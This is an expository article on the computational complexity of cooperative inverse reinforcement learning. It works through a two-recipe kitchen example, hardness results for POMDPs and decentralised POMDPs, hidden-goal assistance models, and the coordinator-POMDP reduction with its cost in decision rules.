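# The computational cost of solving cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and why its experiments stay small

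## The game and what counts as solving it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward. Only the human knows what that reward depends on, and the robot has to work it out during the game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to act on what people want when they are prone to misstate it. Many later papers call the same model an assistance game.

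The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older technique in which a program watches somebody act and infers the reward they are pursuing. IRL assumes that the person acts as an expert would if nobody were there to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach coffee-making. Someone who wants the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask about a button or try making coffee itself. A model with two active players allows for all of this, but finding the best behaviour for two players together can take far more computation than finding it for one. Most experiments with CIRL have used kitchens with a few recipes or small grids. The computation needed for planning is also only one obstacle to a useful assistant. The robot must somehow represent the enormous number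 of goals a person may have, and nobody has a reliable model of how people choose their actions. These three problems are easy to confuse, and progress on one need not help with the others.

### A kitchen and three ways to model it

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) includes a cooking task small enough to follow by hand. A human and a robot cook from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each time step, the human and the robot each add one unit of one ingredient or wait, so each has four actions. The team earns 1 if it makes the meal the human wants and 0 otherwise. The robot starts with no idea which meal that is, and the human cannot simply tell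 it. Malik and colleagues imposed this rule to imitate the trouble people have in specifying what they want. The worked cases below have a horizon, or number of time steps, of two, which allows at most four units, exactly what the soup needs.

Suppose first that the robot cooks alone from a written order. This problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The state is what the pot holds, and the robot can see it. A policy is a table that lists an action for every state and time step. A planner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last time step, choosing the best action in every state at each step.

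Now let the human join in, but by a fixed rule. While the robot puts in the meat, she adds something else that her meal needs, and picks at random if two ingredients qualify. Her wish has become part of the state, and the robot cannot see it. A problem of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible meals, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each of her actions. If she adds bread, the robot reasons that a human who wants a sandwich would certainly have done so and one who wants soup would have done so half the time. Its belief in the sandwich rises from 1/2 to

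(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

A human model is an assumed rule for how the human behaves. As long as this rule stays fixed, the human is part of the environment, and the robot faces a single-agent planning problem. That problem is still harder than the MDP because a policy must cover every belief the robot might come to hold.

The third model, the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), has several agents that share one reward and each act on their own observations. An example is two cooks who cannot talk, one with a view of the pantry and the other with a view of the stove. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) gives the example of two robots that push a box together and lose time whenever they stop to communicate. Each agent has a local policy, which maps the observations it has made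 so far to an action, and the local policies together form a joint policy. What one cook should do depends on what the other has seen and will do about it, so a belief about the kitchen alone is not enough to choose an action. However, a single planner works out all the local policies in advance, and the agents separate only when they act.

### The definition of the game

A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which the players share every observation except one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a tuple,

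M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩,

whose parts have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-step kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both players see | Contents of the pot: 35 possible combinations of up to four units |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions of the human and of the robot | Bread, meat, tomatoes or wait, for each player |
| T(s′ given s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | Probability of the next world state | No chance involved: what the players add goes in |
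| Θ | Parameter set: the values that the reward parameter θ may take | Sandwich, soup |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | Shared reward | 1 for making meal θ, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | Prior over the first state and θ | Empty pot, each meal with probability 1/2 |
| γ | Discount factor from 0 to 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards | 1, so that delay costs nothing |

At the start of the game, the first state and θ are drawn from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees the value of θ, which stays the same throughout the game. At each time step, both players observe the world state and choose an action. They then receive the reward, observe each other's action, and move to a new state drawn from T. The robot's policy takes past states and actions as input, but not past rewards, so the robot has to learn θ from the human's behavior rather than from the rewards it receives.

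The order of moves within a step varies from paper to paper. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first and the robot sees her action before acting, which gives the robot one more observation at every step.

### Why the human has reason to signal

Suppose the human wants soup, and the robot starts with meat and interprets her by the fixed rule above. Bread and tomatoes both belong in the soup, so if she considered only the recipe, she would have no reason to prefer one to the other. But bread raises the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich to 2/3. The robot then cooks for a sandwich, and the soup can't be finished because it needed tomatoes from both players at the second step. If she adds tomatoes instead, the robot's belief in soup rises to 1, the robot adds bread, and she completes the soup with more tomatoes. A human who picks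 at random between the two ingredients when she wants soup gets the meal she wants in three games out of four, counting sandwiches and soups together, while one who always starts a soup with tomatoes gets it every time.

In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. A cook working alone would have no use for waiting, but here it signals that she wants a sandwich, because the robot expects that she would have added tomatoes if she had wanted soup. The literature calls the human's behaviour pedagogic, because she chooses actions that inform the robot, and the robot's behaviour pragmatic, because it interprets her actions as chosen to inform. In their simulations with three ingredients, the optimal pair made the right meal every time, while a robot paired with a human who acted as if alone failed in up to half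 of the games.

With two recipes and two steps, the team could succeed without any signal. Both meals need meat and bread, so the robot can add one and then the other whatever the human does, and leave her to supply either two units of tomatoes or one more of bread. Whether this works depends on how much the recipes have in common.

In an example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so a human who considers only her own turn makes two staples. A robot that assumes she is doing this infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth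 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, the human makes one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

### The best pair, and a person who never agreed to it

A policy pair consists of one policy for the human, who may use θ, and one for the robot, which may not. Its value is the reward that it earns on average,

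V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the average runs over the draws from the prior and over any chance in the transitions and the policies. An optimal policy pair is one whose value no other pair exceeds. Since the players share the reward, they cannot disagree about which pairs these are.

A weaker condition, often used in place of this one, requires each policy to be a best response to the other, meaning that it earns the most possible while the other player's policy stays fixed. Every optimal pair meets this condition because, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, a change by one player only produces another pair, which is scored by the same total. But a pair can meet the condition without being optimal. Suppose that in the two-step kitchen both players always wait. Neither can make a meal alone, because two units are too few, so neither gains anything by changing, and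 the team always earns 0. A method that improves one policy at a time can stop at such a pair.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing an optimal pair is not the same as "solving" the game. The pair represents the best that the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, but a real person has made no such arrangement with the robot. In the kitchen example, this can ruin the meal. Two routines both start with the robot adding meat. In the first, the human adds bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot then adds bread in either case. In the second, she adds bread if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, and the robot responds to bread with tomatoes and to waiting with bread. Each routine earns 1 in every game, so each is optimal. But if the human follows the first routine and the robot follows the second, then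 when she wants a sandwich, she adds bread and the robot adds tomatoes, which ruins the sandwich even though both followed their routines correctly.

Economists and computer scientists call this a coordination problem, and they studied it before CIRL existed. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) covers two ways for agents with one shared utility to coordinate, by following conventions imposed from outside or by learning their own. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999), which the 2016 paper cites for its warning, proposes adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world, so that agents can weigh the chance of a misunderstanding when they decide what to do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead rely on a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for both sides to pick it unprompted,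 as noon does for a meeting. In their model, the reference that stands out is how a person would act with no robot present.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the coordination problem to future work. A central computation assumes that somebody can program both players. They call this clearly infeasible in reality, though it may help in training people to be better teachers. The coordination problem also involves more than choosing among several optimal pairs of policies, because a person may not follow any optimal policy. In a pilot with twelve people, Malik and colleagues told participants which robot assumed it was being taught, but a stranger using a robot at home would not have that information.

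Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in later work on a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. The computational challenge is that the number of policy pairs is exponential in the size of the game. The coordination challenge is that two players who learn separately must still arrive at compatible policies. Most papers that speak of "solving" a CIRL game mean the computational challenge. For example, Malik and colleagues define a solution as a pair of policies that maximises the expected reward. An algorithm can find such a pair and still leave open what the robot should do with a person who does not know those policies.

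### How to measure the difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size n of the input, which for a planning problem is the length of its description. It works with yes-or-no questions, so "find the best pair" becomes "is there a pair that earns at least K?" The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n³, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. At n = 50, n³ is 125,000 and 2ⁿ is about a million billion.

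P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. Assembling a large one may take an unfeasibly long search, but you can see at a glance whether the finished puzzle is correct.

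PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For problems in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long. A joint policy for a Dec-POMDP can be that long because it needs an entry for every sequence of observations that an agent might make.

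Each class contains the ones before it, but it is not known whether each is strictly larger than its neighbour. That P differs from NP is a conjecture, often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. P and NEXP, the two ends of the chain, provably differ. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for the hard problem would give a fast method for all of them. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. It is therefore proven that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, while for PSPACE-complete problems this is only a well-supported belief.

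Results of this kind concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm solves every instance correctly, but many instances may still be easy. The two-meal kitchen can be solved by hand whatever class the general problem falls in, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a family of CIRL games that a short procedure solves exactly. Even where finding the best pair is hard, that alone does not rule out finding a good one quickly. Theorists still have a reason to prefer the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* record the common observation that it is often a more reliable measure of difficulty than the average case, unless one can make fairly specific assumptions. A theorem about Dec-POMDPs in general does not by itself show that CIRL games, with their single private fact, are just as hard, because hardness carries over from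 a special family of problems to the general one that contains it, but not the other way.

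## What was known about the difficulty before 2016

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the CIRL game, complexity theorists had already classified two related problems, one simpler and one more general. They had shown that planning for one agent that cannot see the full state is PSPACE-complete, and that planning for two agents with different observations is NEXP-complete. The proofs show which feature makes each problem hard, and a human-robot team may or may not have that feature. Separately, researchers had studied assistants that help a person without knowing the person's goal.

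### One agent that cannot see everything

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared planning with a full view of the state (an MDP) and without one (a POMDP). An algorithm can find the best policy for an MDP in polynomial time, but they proved that the problem is P-complete, which means that using many processors most likely would not speed it up much. They also proved that planning in a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete.

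A planner can keep its memory use polynomial by exploring one possible future at a time. It follows a single sequence of actions and observations to the horizon, records the outcome, and reuses the same memory for the next sequence. This takes exponential time and requires a fairly short horizon. Bernstein and colleagues state the result for horizons smaller than the number of states.

The other half of the proof translates logical statements into planning problems. One such statement is that for every value of x there is a value of y that makes both "x or y" and "not x or not y" true. This is true because y can always be the opposite of x. It is a standard PSPACE-complete problem to decide whether longer statements of this kind, with many alternations of "for every" and "there is", are true.

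The example becomes a POMDP if one of the two clauses is picked at random and hidden from the agent. A coin toss then sets x, the agent sees the result and sets y, and it earns 1 if the hidden clause is true. If the agent knew the clause, it could satisfy that one and ignore the other. Since it does not, it can be sure of the reward only by making both clauses true however the coin falls. An agent that always sets y to true earns 3/4 on average, because it fails when x is true and the hidden clause is the second. A policy that earns 1 on average exists exactly when the statement holds, so a fast method for solving POMDPs would also decide every such statement quickly. The problem is hard because one plan has to work for many hidden possibilities at once, as it does for an assistant with an unknown goal.

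### Counting policies

A deterministic policy, which leaves nothing to chance, fixes one action for every sequence of observations that the agent may make. There is one action to fix at the first step, |O| at the second if there are |O| possible observations, |O|² at the third, and so on. Over a horizon of h steps, this adds up to (|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1) choices, each among |A| actions. The number of policies, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, is therefore

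|A|^((|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1)).

With two actions, two observations and five steps, an agent has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices to make and 2³¹ policies, about 2.1 billion. A sixth step raises the number of policies to 2⁶³. Two such agents have 2⁶² joint policies over five steps, about 4.6 billion billion. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) notes that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal over a finite horizon, so a computer could in principle evaluate every deterministic joint policy and keep the best. The time this takes is doubly exponential in the horizon, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially with the number of steps.

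The number of policies alone does not explain why decentralised control takes more computation. The problem would be easier if the same two agents shared all their observations and a single planner chose both their actions, even though there would be more policies. The pair would then have four joint actions and four joint observations, which gives 4³⁴¹ = 2⁶⁸² policies, compared with 2⁶² in the decentralised case.

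The planner can divide the shared problem into small pieces because, once a particular sequence of joint actions and observations has occurred, the best way to continue does not depend on what the pair would have done after a different sequence. There are 1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 + 65,536 = 69,905 such sequences that can precede one of the five decisions. The planner works backwards through them and picks the best of four joint actions after each. The work therefore grows exponentially with the horizon, rather than doubly exponentially.

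Once the agents are separate, a planner can no longer settle any one choice without considering the others. The first agent's best action depends on what the second will do, and the second acts on observations that the first has not seen. The second agent's best actions depend in turn on what the first would do after every sequence of observations that the second considers possible, including sequences that did not occur.

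Holding one agent's policy fixed leaves the other with an ordinary POMDP, which is easier to solve. Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies finds a best response for each agent in turn while the other's policy stays fixed. It can stop at a suboptimal pair of policies because neither agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone, even if changing both policies would.

### Two agents and a tiling puzzle

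Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1982 that even a simple decentralised decision problem with two decision makers is NP-complete. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved the much stronger result that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete when the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The problem is in NEXP because an algorithm can guess a joint policy, write it down and calculate its expected reward in exponential time.

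The hardness proof uses a puzzle about covering an n × n board with square tiles. The input lists the types of tile, which types may sit side by side, which may sit one above the other, and the number n. The problem is to decide whether tiles of these types can cover the board under these rules, with a given type in the top left corner. The input can be short even when the board is very large, because n is written in binary. Writing 1,024 takes only eleven binary digits, but a 1,024 × 1,024 board has more than a million squares.

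In the planning problem built from this puzzle, chance draws two squares and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit, which takes 40 steps for n = 1,024. Each agent then names a tile for its own square without knowing the other agent's square. The team earns −1 if the agents name different tiles for the same square, if they name tiles that do not fit together for neighbouring squares, or if the first agent has the corner and names the wrong type of tile. Otherwise it earns 0. The agents can avoid every penalty only if they both answer from the same correct arrangement of the whole board, so a joint policy that earns 0 on average exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

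Each agent sees only one of the two squares, like a witness questioned in a separate room, so it needs an answer ready for every square, and all its answers must fit all of the other agent's. An agent that saw both squares could make up two matching tiles on the spot, even if no correct arrangement of the board existed.

In this construction, part of the state is hidden from both agents. In the 2002 journal version, Bernstein and colleagues, now including Robert Givan, removed that feature and proved that the problem is NEXP-hard even for two agents whose observations together reveal the full state, a case the conference paper had left open. In the new proof, the agents name their tiles and then repeat their squares back bit by bit. The process checks one bit from each agent against the original, and an agent cannot tell which of its bits will be checked, so it must repeat them all correctly.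 Planning for a team can thus be this hard simply because information is divided among its members, even if together they have all of it.

This is directly relevant to CIRL because a human and a robot together also see everything. The journal version also gives a more precise estimate of the running time. The worst cases take more than exponential time if NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Theorists believe that NEXP is larger but have not proved it.

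### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Before CIRL, researchers had also studied a model much closer to a household robot. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call it a hidden-goal MDP and define it as a tuple,

⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩.

Here S is the set of world states and G is a finite set of goals, such as dishes a person may want to cook. A and A′ are the actions of the human and the assistant, who take turns. T gives the transition probabilities, R is the reward, and I_S and I_G are the distributions of the first state and the goal. The human's policy, π, gives the probability of each of her actions in each state for each goal, and it need not be a good policy. The assistant sees the state and the human's actions but not her goal, and it tries to maximise the expected total reward.

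A hidden-goal MDP, in which only the goal is hidden and it stays fixed during an episode, is no easier than a general POMDP in the worst case. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that deciding whether the assistant can earn a given expected reward over a short horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic effect. Making actions deterministic lowers the complexity of general POMDPs to NP-complete, but not that of hidden-goal MDPs, because the human's behavior can still be random.

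The proof again translates logical statements, with each clause becoming a possible goal. The assistant sets the "there is" variables, and the human sets the "for every" variables at random. Fern and colleagues describe the resulting cases as "quite pathological", because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until the assistant can no longer use the information, whereas people usually reveal more.

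They therefore defined a narrower class of problems, the helper-action MDP, in which each human action has a matching helper action. For example, the assistant can open a door for the human, and the team earns a reward of 1 if she was going to walk through it next. She always accepts help that suits her goal, and unsuitable help carries no penalty. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, though the proof now relies on randomness in the environment. However, a very simple policy has a performance guarantee.

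The policy is short-sighted (myopic): it considers only the next offer and never plans to gather information. After a history H, let C(H) be the set of goals that are still possible, and let G(s, a) be the set of goals for which the human would accept action a in state s. The assistant offers the help whose matching action a maximises

I_G(C(H) ∩ G(s, a)),

the total prior probability of the goals that are still possible and for which the offer would be welcome. Fern and colleagues compared this policy with an assistant that knows the goal and so never has an offer refused. The expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which is never more than log₂|G|. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most ten wrong offers, however long the episode lasts.

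The bound holds because each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the assistant offers a and the human does b instead. If the goals that suit a held at least half of the probability, the refusal has eliminated all of them. If they held less than half, so did the goals that suit b, because the assistant offers the action whose goals have the highest total probability, and only goals that suit b can remain. No policy can do much better in general, because in some helper-action MDPs every policy makes at least (log₂|G|)/2 wrong offers on average. The short-sighted policy is optimal if the human has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal.

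The guarantee depends on mistakes being harmless, like opening the wrong door. It doesn't cover the kitchen from the previous section, where putting a tomato in a sandwich by mistake ruins the meal. Fern and Tadepalli noted that they had no comparable result for hidden-goal MDPs in general.

Fern and colleagues' practical method estimated the goal, made short-sighted choices based on that estimate, and optionally added a small amount of search. They tested it on a program that suggests folders to a computer user. A simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 for the existing program and 2.6 for the Windows default. Part of the gain came from revising the suggestions after every click, and part from considering every folder in the hierarchy. Fern and colleagues estimated that the problem had 2 × 10⁸ states and judged that exact planning would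 take too much computation, since the program would have to plan again after every action. By contrast, an earlier system that prompted people with dementia through washing their hands had a single known goal and only 1,280 states, so its designers could solve the planning problem exactly.

Fern and colleagues named two obstacles, the amount of computation required and the lack of an accurate user model in a newly installed assistant. They addressed the second by assuming that people act close to rationally and correcting the model as the assistant observed its user.

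In a hidden-goal MDP, the user is part of the environment, however she is modelled. Her policy π is an input, and the planner optimises only the assistant's policy. Fern and colleagues assume she is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. A solution therefore cannot include her teaching the assistant. In the two-step kitchen, for example, no plan for the robot could make the human start her soup with tomatoes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this as the key difference from their own model, in which both policies can be chosen.

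### What this implied for a human and a robot

Letting the planner choose the human's policy as well turns the problem into a Dec-POMDP. The general bound then applies, and an algorithm for general Dec-POMDPs may take doubly exponential time. But this was only an upper bound for CIRL games, which might be easier to solve. In the tiling proof, each agent holds information that the other cannot see, whereas the robot in a CIRL game has no private information. If the human knows the robot's policy and that policy is deterministic, she can predict the robot's next action exactly.

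None of these hardness results specifically addressed teams in which one player knows everything and the planner can choose how she acts on that knowledge. Bernstein and colleagues used an all-seeing agent in their 2000 paper, but only as a device in their proofs. They added a third agent, which sees the full state but has only one available action, to a two-agent Dec-POMDP. This showed that the problem is NEXP-complete for three or more agents even if their observations together reveal the full state. Adding such an agent to a POMDP gives a two-agent problem that is still PSPACE-hard, so complete knowledge on one side does not make planning easy. Unlike the human in a CIRL game, however, the added agent cannot convey what it knows through its choice of actions.

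Bernstein and colleagues thought their results could steer researchers away from seeking easy reductions of decentralised problems to centralised ones. But the journal version of their paper also mentions a tractable algorithm, published by Hsu and Marcus in 1982, for agents that share their state information at every time step. In a CIRL game, the human and the robot share all information at every step except the reward parameter θ.

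## The reduction to a single planner's problem

In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) turned the planning problem of a team whose members share part of what they know into the problem of one imagined coordinator, who sees only what every member sees. Four years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this method from control theory to CIRL games, where a single fact is private, and obtained their main theorem about computation.

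### Planning from what everyone knows

The coordinator gives an agent a rule rather than a single action, because the best action may depend on something only that agent has seen. The rule lists an action for each thing the agent may privately know. The agent looks up its own information in the rule and takes the action listed.

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate how this shrinks the search with two agents that each act once. Both see the same yes-or-no signal, each also sees a private yes-or-no signal, and each has two actions. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals an agent might see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the pair has 256. The coordinator sees the shared signal, then gives each agent a rule for choosing an action based on its private signal. There are four possible rules per agent, so there are 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared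 signal. The choice for "yes" doesn't affect which pair is best for "no", so the coordinator can find the optimum by comparing 16 + 16 = 32 pairs.

Over several time steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP. It acts by issuing rules, observes whatever the agents newly share, and keeps a belief about what it can't observe. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) calls the coordinator "virtual", and no actual coordinator is needed. Its belief depends only on shared information, so every agent can compute the same belief and the same rules, then follow its own rule. Beliefs that also used private observations could differ between agents.

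This reduction makes the hidden state large, because it must include every agent's private history, which determines what the agent will do under a given rule. In the five-step problem from the previous section, two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. If they share nothing, each may have any of 16 histories by the fifth decision, so the hidden state has 16 × 16 = 256 times as many values as the world state. A rule must give an action for each of the 16 histories, so each agent has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules, and there are about 4.3 billion pairs of rules. The size of the hidden state and the number of pairs both keep growing with the horizon.

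### The coordinator of a CIRL game

In a CIRL game, the private information never grows, because it consists of θ alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define a coordinator POMDP whose hidden state is just the pair (s, θ). The coordinator's action is a pair (δᴴ, aᴿ). The decision rule δᴴ: Θ → Aᴴ gives the human one action for each value of θ. The robot has no private information, so aᴿ is an ordinary action. In the kitchen example, one coordinator action is "the human adds bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot adds bread". The coordinator then observes the human's action and the new world state.

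Every CIRL game with world states S and parameter set Θ has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states (Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper). For any policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same expected sum of discounted rewards. The two-step kitchen has 35 possible pots and two recipes, so its coordinator POMDP has 70 hidden states.

The proof shows that policy pairs and coordinator policies can simulate each other. Given any policy pair and a shared history h, the robot's policy gives one action, and the human's policy gives one action for each θ, which defines a decision rule δᴴ(θ) = πᴴ(θ; h). A coordinator that issues this rule and this robot action after every h reproduces the pair's play exactly. Conversely, a coordinator policy depends only on shared history, so both players can compute its instructions at each step. The human applies the rule to her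 θ, and the robot takes the action assigned to it. Every policy pair therefore has a coordinator policy of equal value, and every coordinator policy has such a policy pair, so the best coordinator policy yields an optimal policy pair.

One reviewer called this proof "either wrong or not clear enough" in a report put online by NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that published the paper. The reviewer objected that the robot cannot simulate a coordinator whose actions include a rule for the human. But the robot only has to work out the rule, which it can write down as a complete table without knowing which entry the human will use.

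A corollary describes what the players need to remember. Smallwood and Sondik had proved in 1973 that an optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, together with the number of steps left if the horizon is finite. The coordinator sees the world state, so its only uncertainty is about θ, and its belief about θ is the same as the robot's. There are therefore optimal policies of the form

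πᴴ: S × Δ(Θ) × Θ → Aᴴ and πᴿ: S × Δ(Θ) → Aᴿ,

where Δ(Θ) is the set of probability distributions over Θ. In the kitchen, neither player has to remember who added what. The contents of the pot, the belief about the recipe and the time left are enough, and the human also uses her θ.

The corollary guarantees this for at least one optimal pair of policies, but not for the robot's best response to an arbitrary person. If a cook always copies what the robot did two steps earlier, the robot has to remember its own past actions to predict hers. Nayyar and colleagues make the same point about teams in general. Because of this, they could not have proved their result by improving one agent's policy at a time.

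With the corollary, a planner can work backwards from the last step, as in an MDP. Write V_t(s, b) for the most that the team can expect to earn from step t onwards, in world state s with belief b. Then

V_t(s, b) = max over (δᴴ, aᴿ) of Σ_θ b(θ) [ R(s, δᴴ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ given s, δᴴ(θ), aᴿ) V_{t+1}(s′, b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after the human has taken the action δᴴ(θ).

### How a decision rule moves the belief

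The new belief follows from Bayes' rule. Once the coordinator has issued δᴴ and the human has taken action aᴴ,

b′(θ) = b(θ) · 1[δᴴ(θ) = aᴴ] / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) · 1[δᴴ(θ′) = aᴴ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The new world state adds no further evidence, because the actions lead to it with the same probability whatever θ is.

Suppose both recipes have probability 1/2, and the coordinator issues the rule "tomatoes for soup, wait for a sandwich" and tells the robot to add meat. If the human adds tomatoes, the belief in soup becomes

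(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

If she waits instead, the same calculation gives the sandwich probability 1. The rule assigns a different action to each recipe, so the team can finish the right meal and earn a reward of 1 either way.

Now suppose the rule is "bread for soup, bread for a sandwich", with the robot again adding meat. The human adds bread, and the belief in soup becomes

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2,

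exactly what it was before. Bread and meat belong in both meals, so nothing has gone wrong yet. But the soup still needs tomatoes from both players, and tomatoes from the robot would spoil a sandwich. The robot can serve only one of the two recipes with its last action, so the team earns 1/2 on average. In this kitchen, no opening rule that gives both recipes the same action can do better.

The human's action is informative only to someone who knows the rule behind it. Waiting means "sandwich" under the separating rule above, but it would mean "soup" under a rule that reserved bread for sandwiches. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it a distinctive feature of these games that the belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action she took. The coordinator always knows the rule because it chose it. A robot working with a real person does not know the rule, so it still faces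 the coordination problem.

Intermediate beliefs such as the 2/3 in the first section arise when the human chooses at random. The coordinator does not need random rules, because a POMDP with a finite horizon always has a deterministic optimal policy. Under a deterministic rule, an observation can only eliminate recipes, and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. From a given prior over n recipes, the coordinator can therefore reach at most 2ⁿ − 1 beliefs, one for each non-empty set of remaining recipes, which is 3 for two recipes and 1,023 for ten. With only four actions available, the human's first move cannot distinguish all ten recipes, so some uncertainty remains after it.

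### The price of the reduction

In the two-step kitchen, the reduction shrinks the search from about 1.1 billion policy pairs to at most 16,384 comparisons. The human's policy specifies an action for each recipe at the first step, and for each combination of recipe and robot action at the second, which makes 2 + 8 = 10 choices among four actions. The robot's policy has 1 + 4 = 5 such choices, so there are 4¹⁵ policy pairs. The coordinator has 64 possible instructions at the first step. Each can lead to at most four different human actions, and after each action the coordinator compares 64 instructions for the second step, which gives at most 64 × 4 × 64 comparisons.

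The figure of 64 is where the difficulty returns. A decision rule picks one of |Aᴴ| actions separately for each value of θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules. Each can go with any robot action, which gives the coordinator

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

actions in all. With four actions per player, every additional recipe multiplies this number by four, while it adds only 35 hidden states.

| Recipes | Hidden states | Decision rules | Coordinator actions |
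|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 140 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 350 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

If the human follows a fixed rule, the robot chooses among four actions, however many recipes there are. The coordinator has millions of options only because it must also plan what the human would do for each meal she might want. What she would do if she wanted a different meal matters because it determines what the robot can infer from the action she takes.

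Malik and colleagues measured the effect in a version of the kitchen with two ingredients, which leaves each player three actions. They used exact value iteration, a standard method that builds all potentially optimal plans backwards from the horizon and picks the best one for the initial belief. The method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three. With four, it ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. When they raised the number of ingredients to three, it did not finish within two hours.

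The coordinator had only 27 actions in the game that took 4.4 seconds, 81 in the one that took 395 seconds, and 243 in the one that failed. These numbers compound with each step, because a plan specifies a coordinator action for now and a further plan for each of the three actions the human may take. Before any pruning, even two steps allow 27⁴ plans (about 530,000) with two recipes, 43 million with three, and 3.5 billion with four.

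Some of this computation is needed only because exact value iteration plans for every possible belief, although the coordinator can reach only a few. A planner for the two-step kitchen with three ingredients could instead consider every pot, every reachable belief and every instruction at each step. With four recipes, it would examine 35 × 15 × 1,024 combinations, or about 540,000, which is easy for a computer. With ten recipes, it would examine about 150 billion. A better method can therefore solve larger games, but the number of decision rules soon becomes too large for any planner that has to go through them one by one.

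### What the theorem does and does not establish

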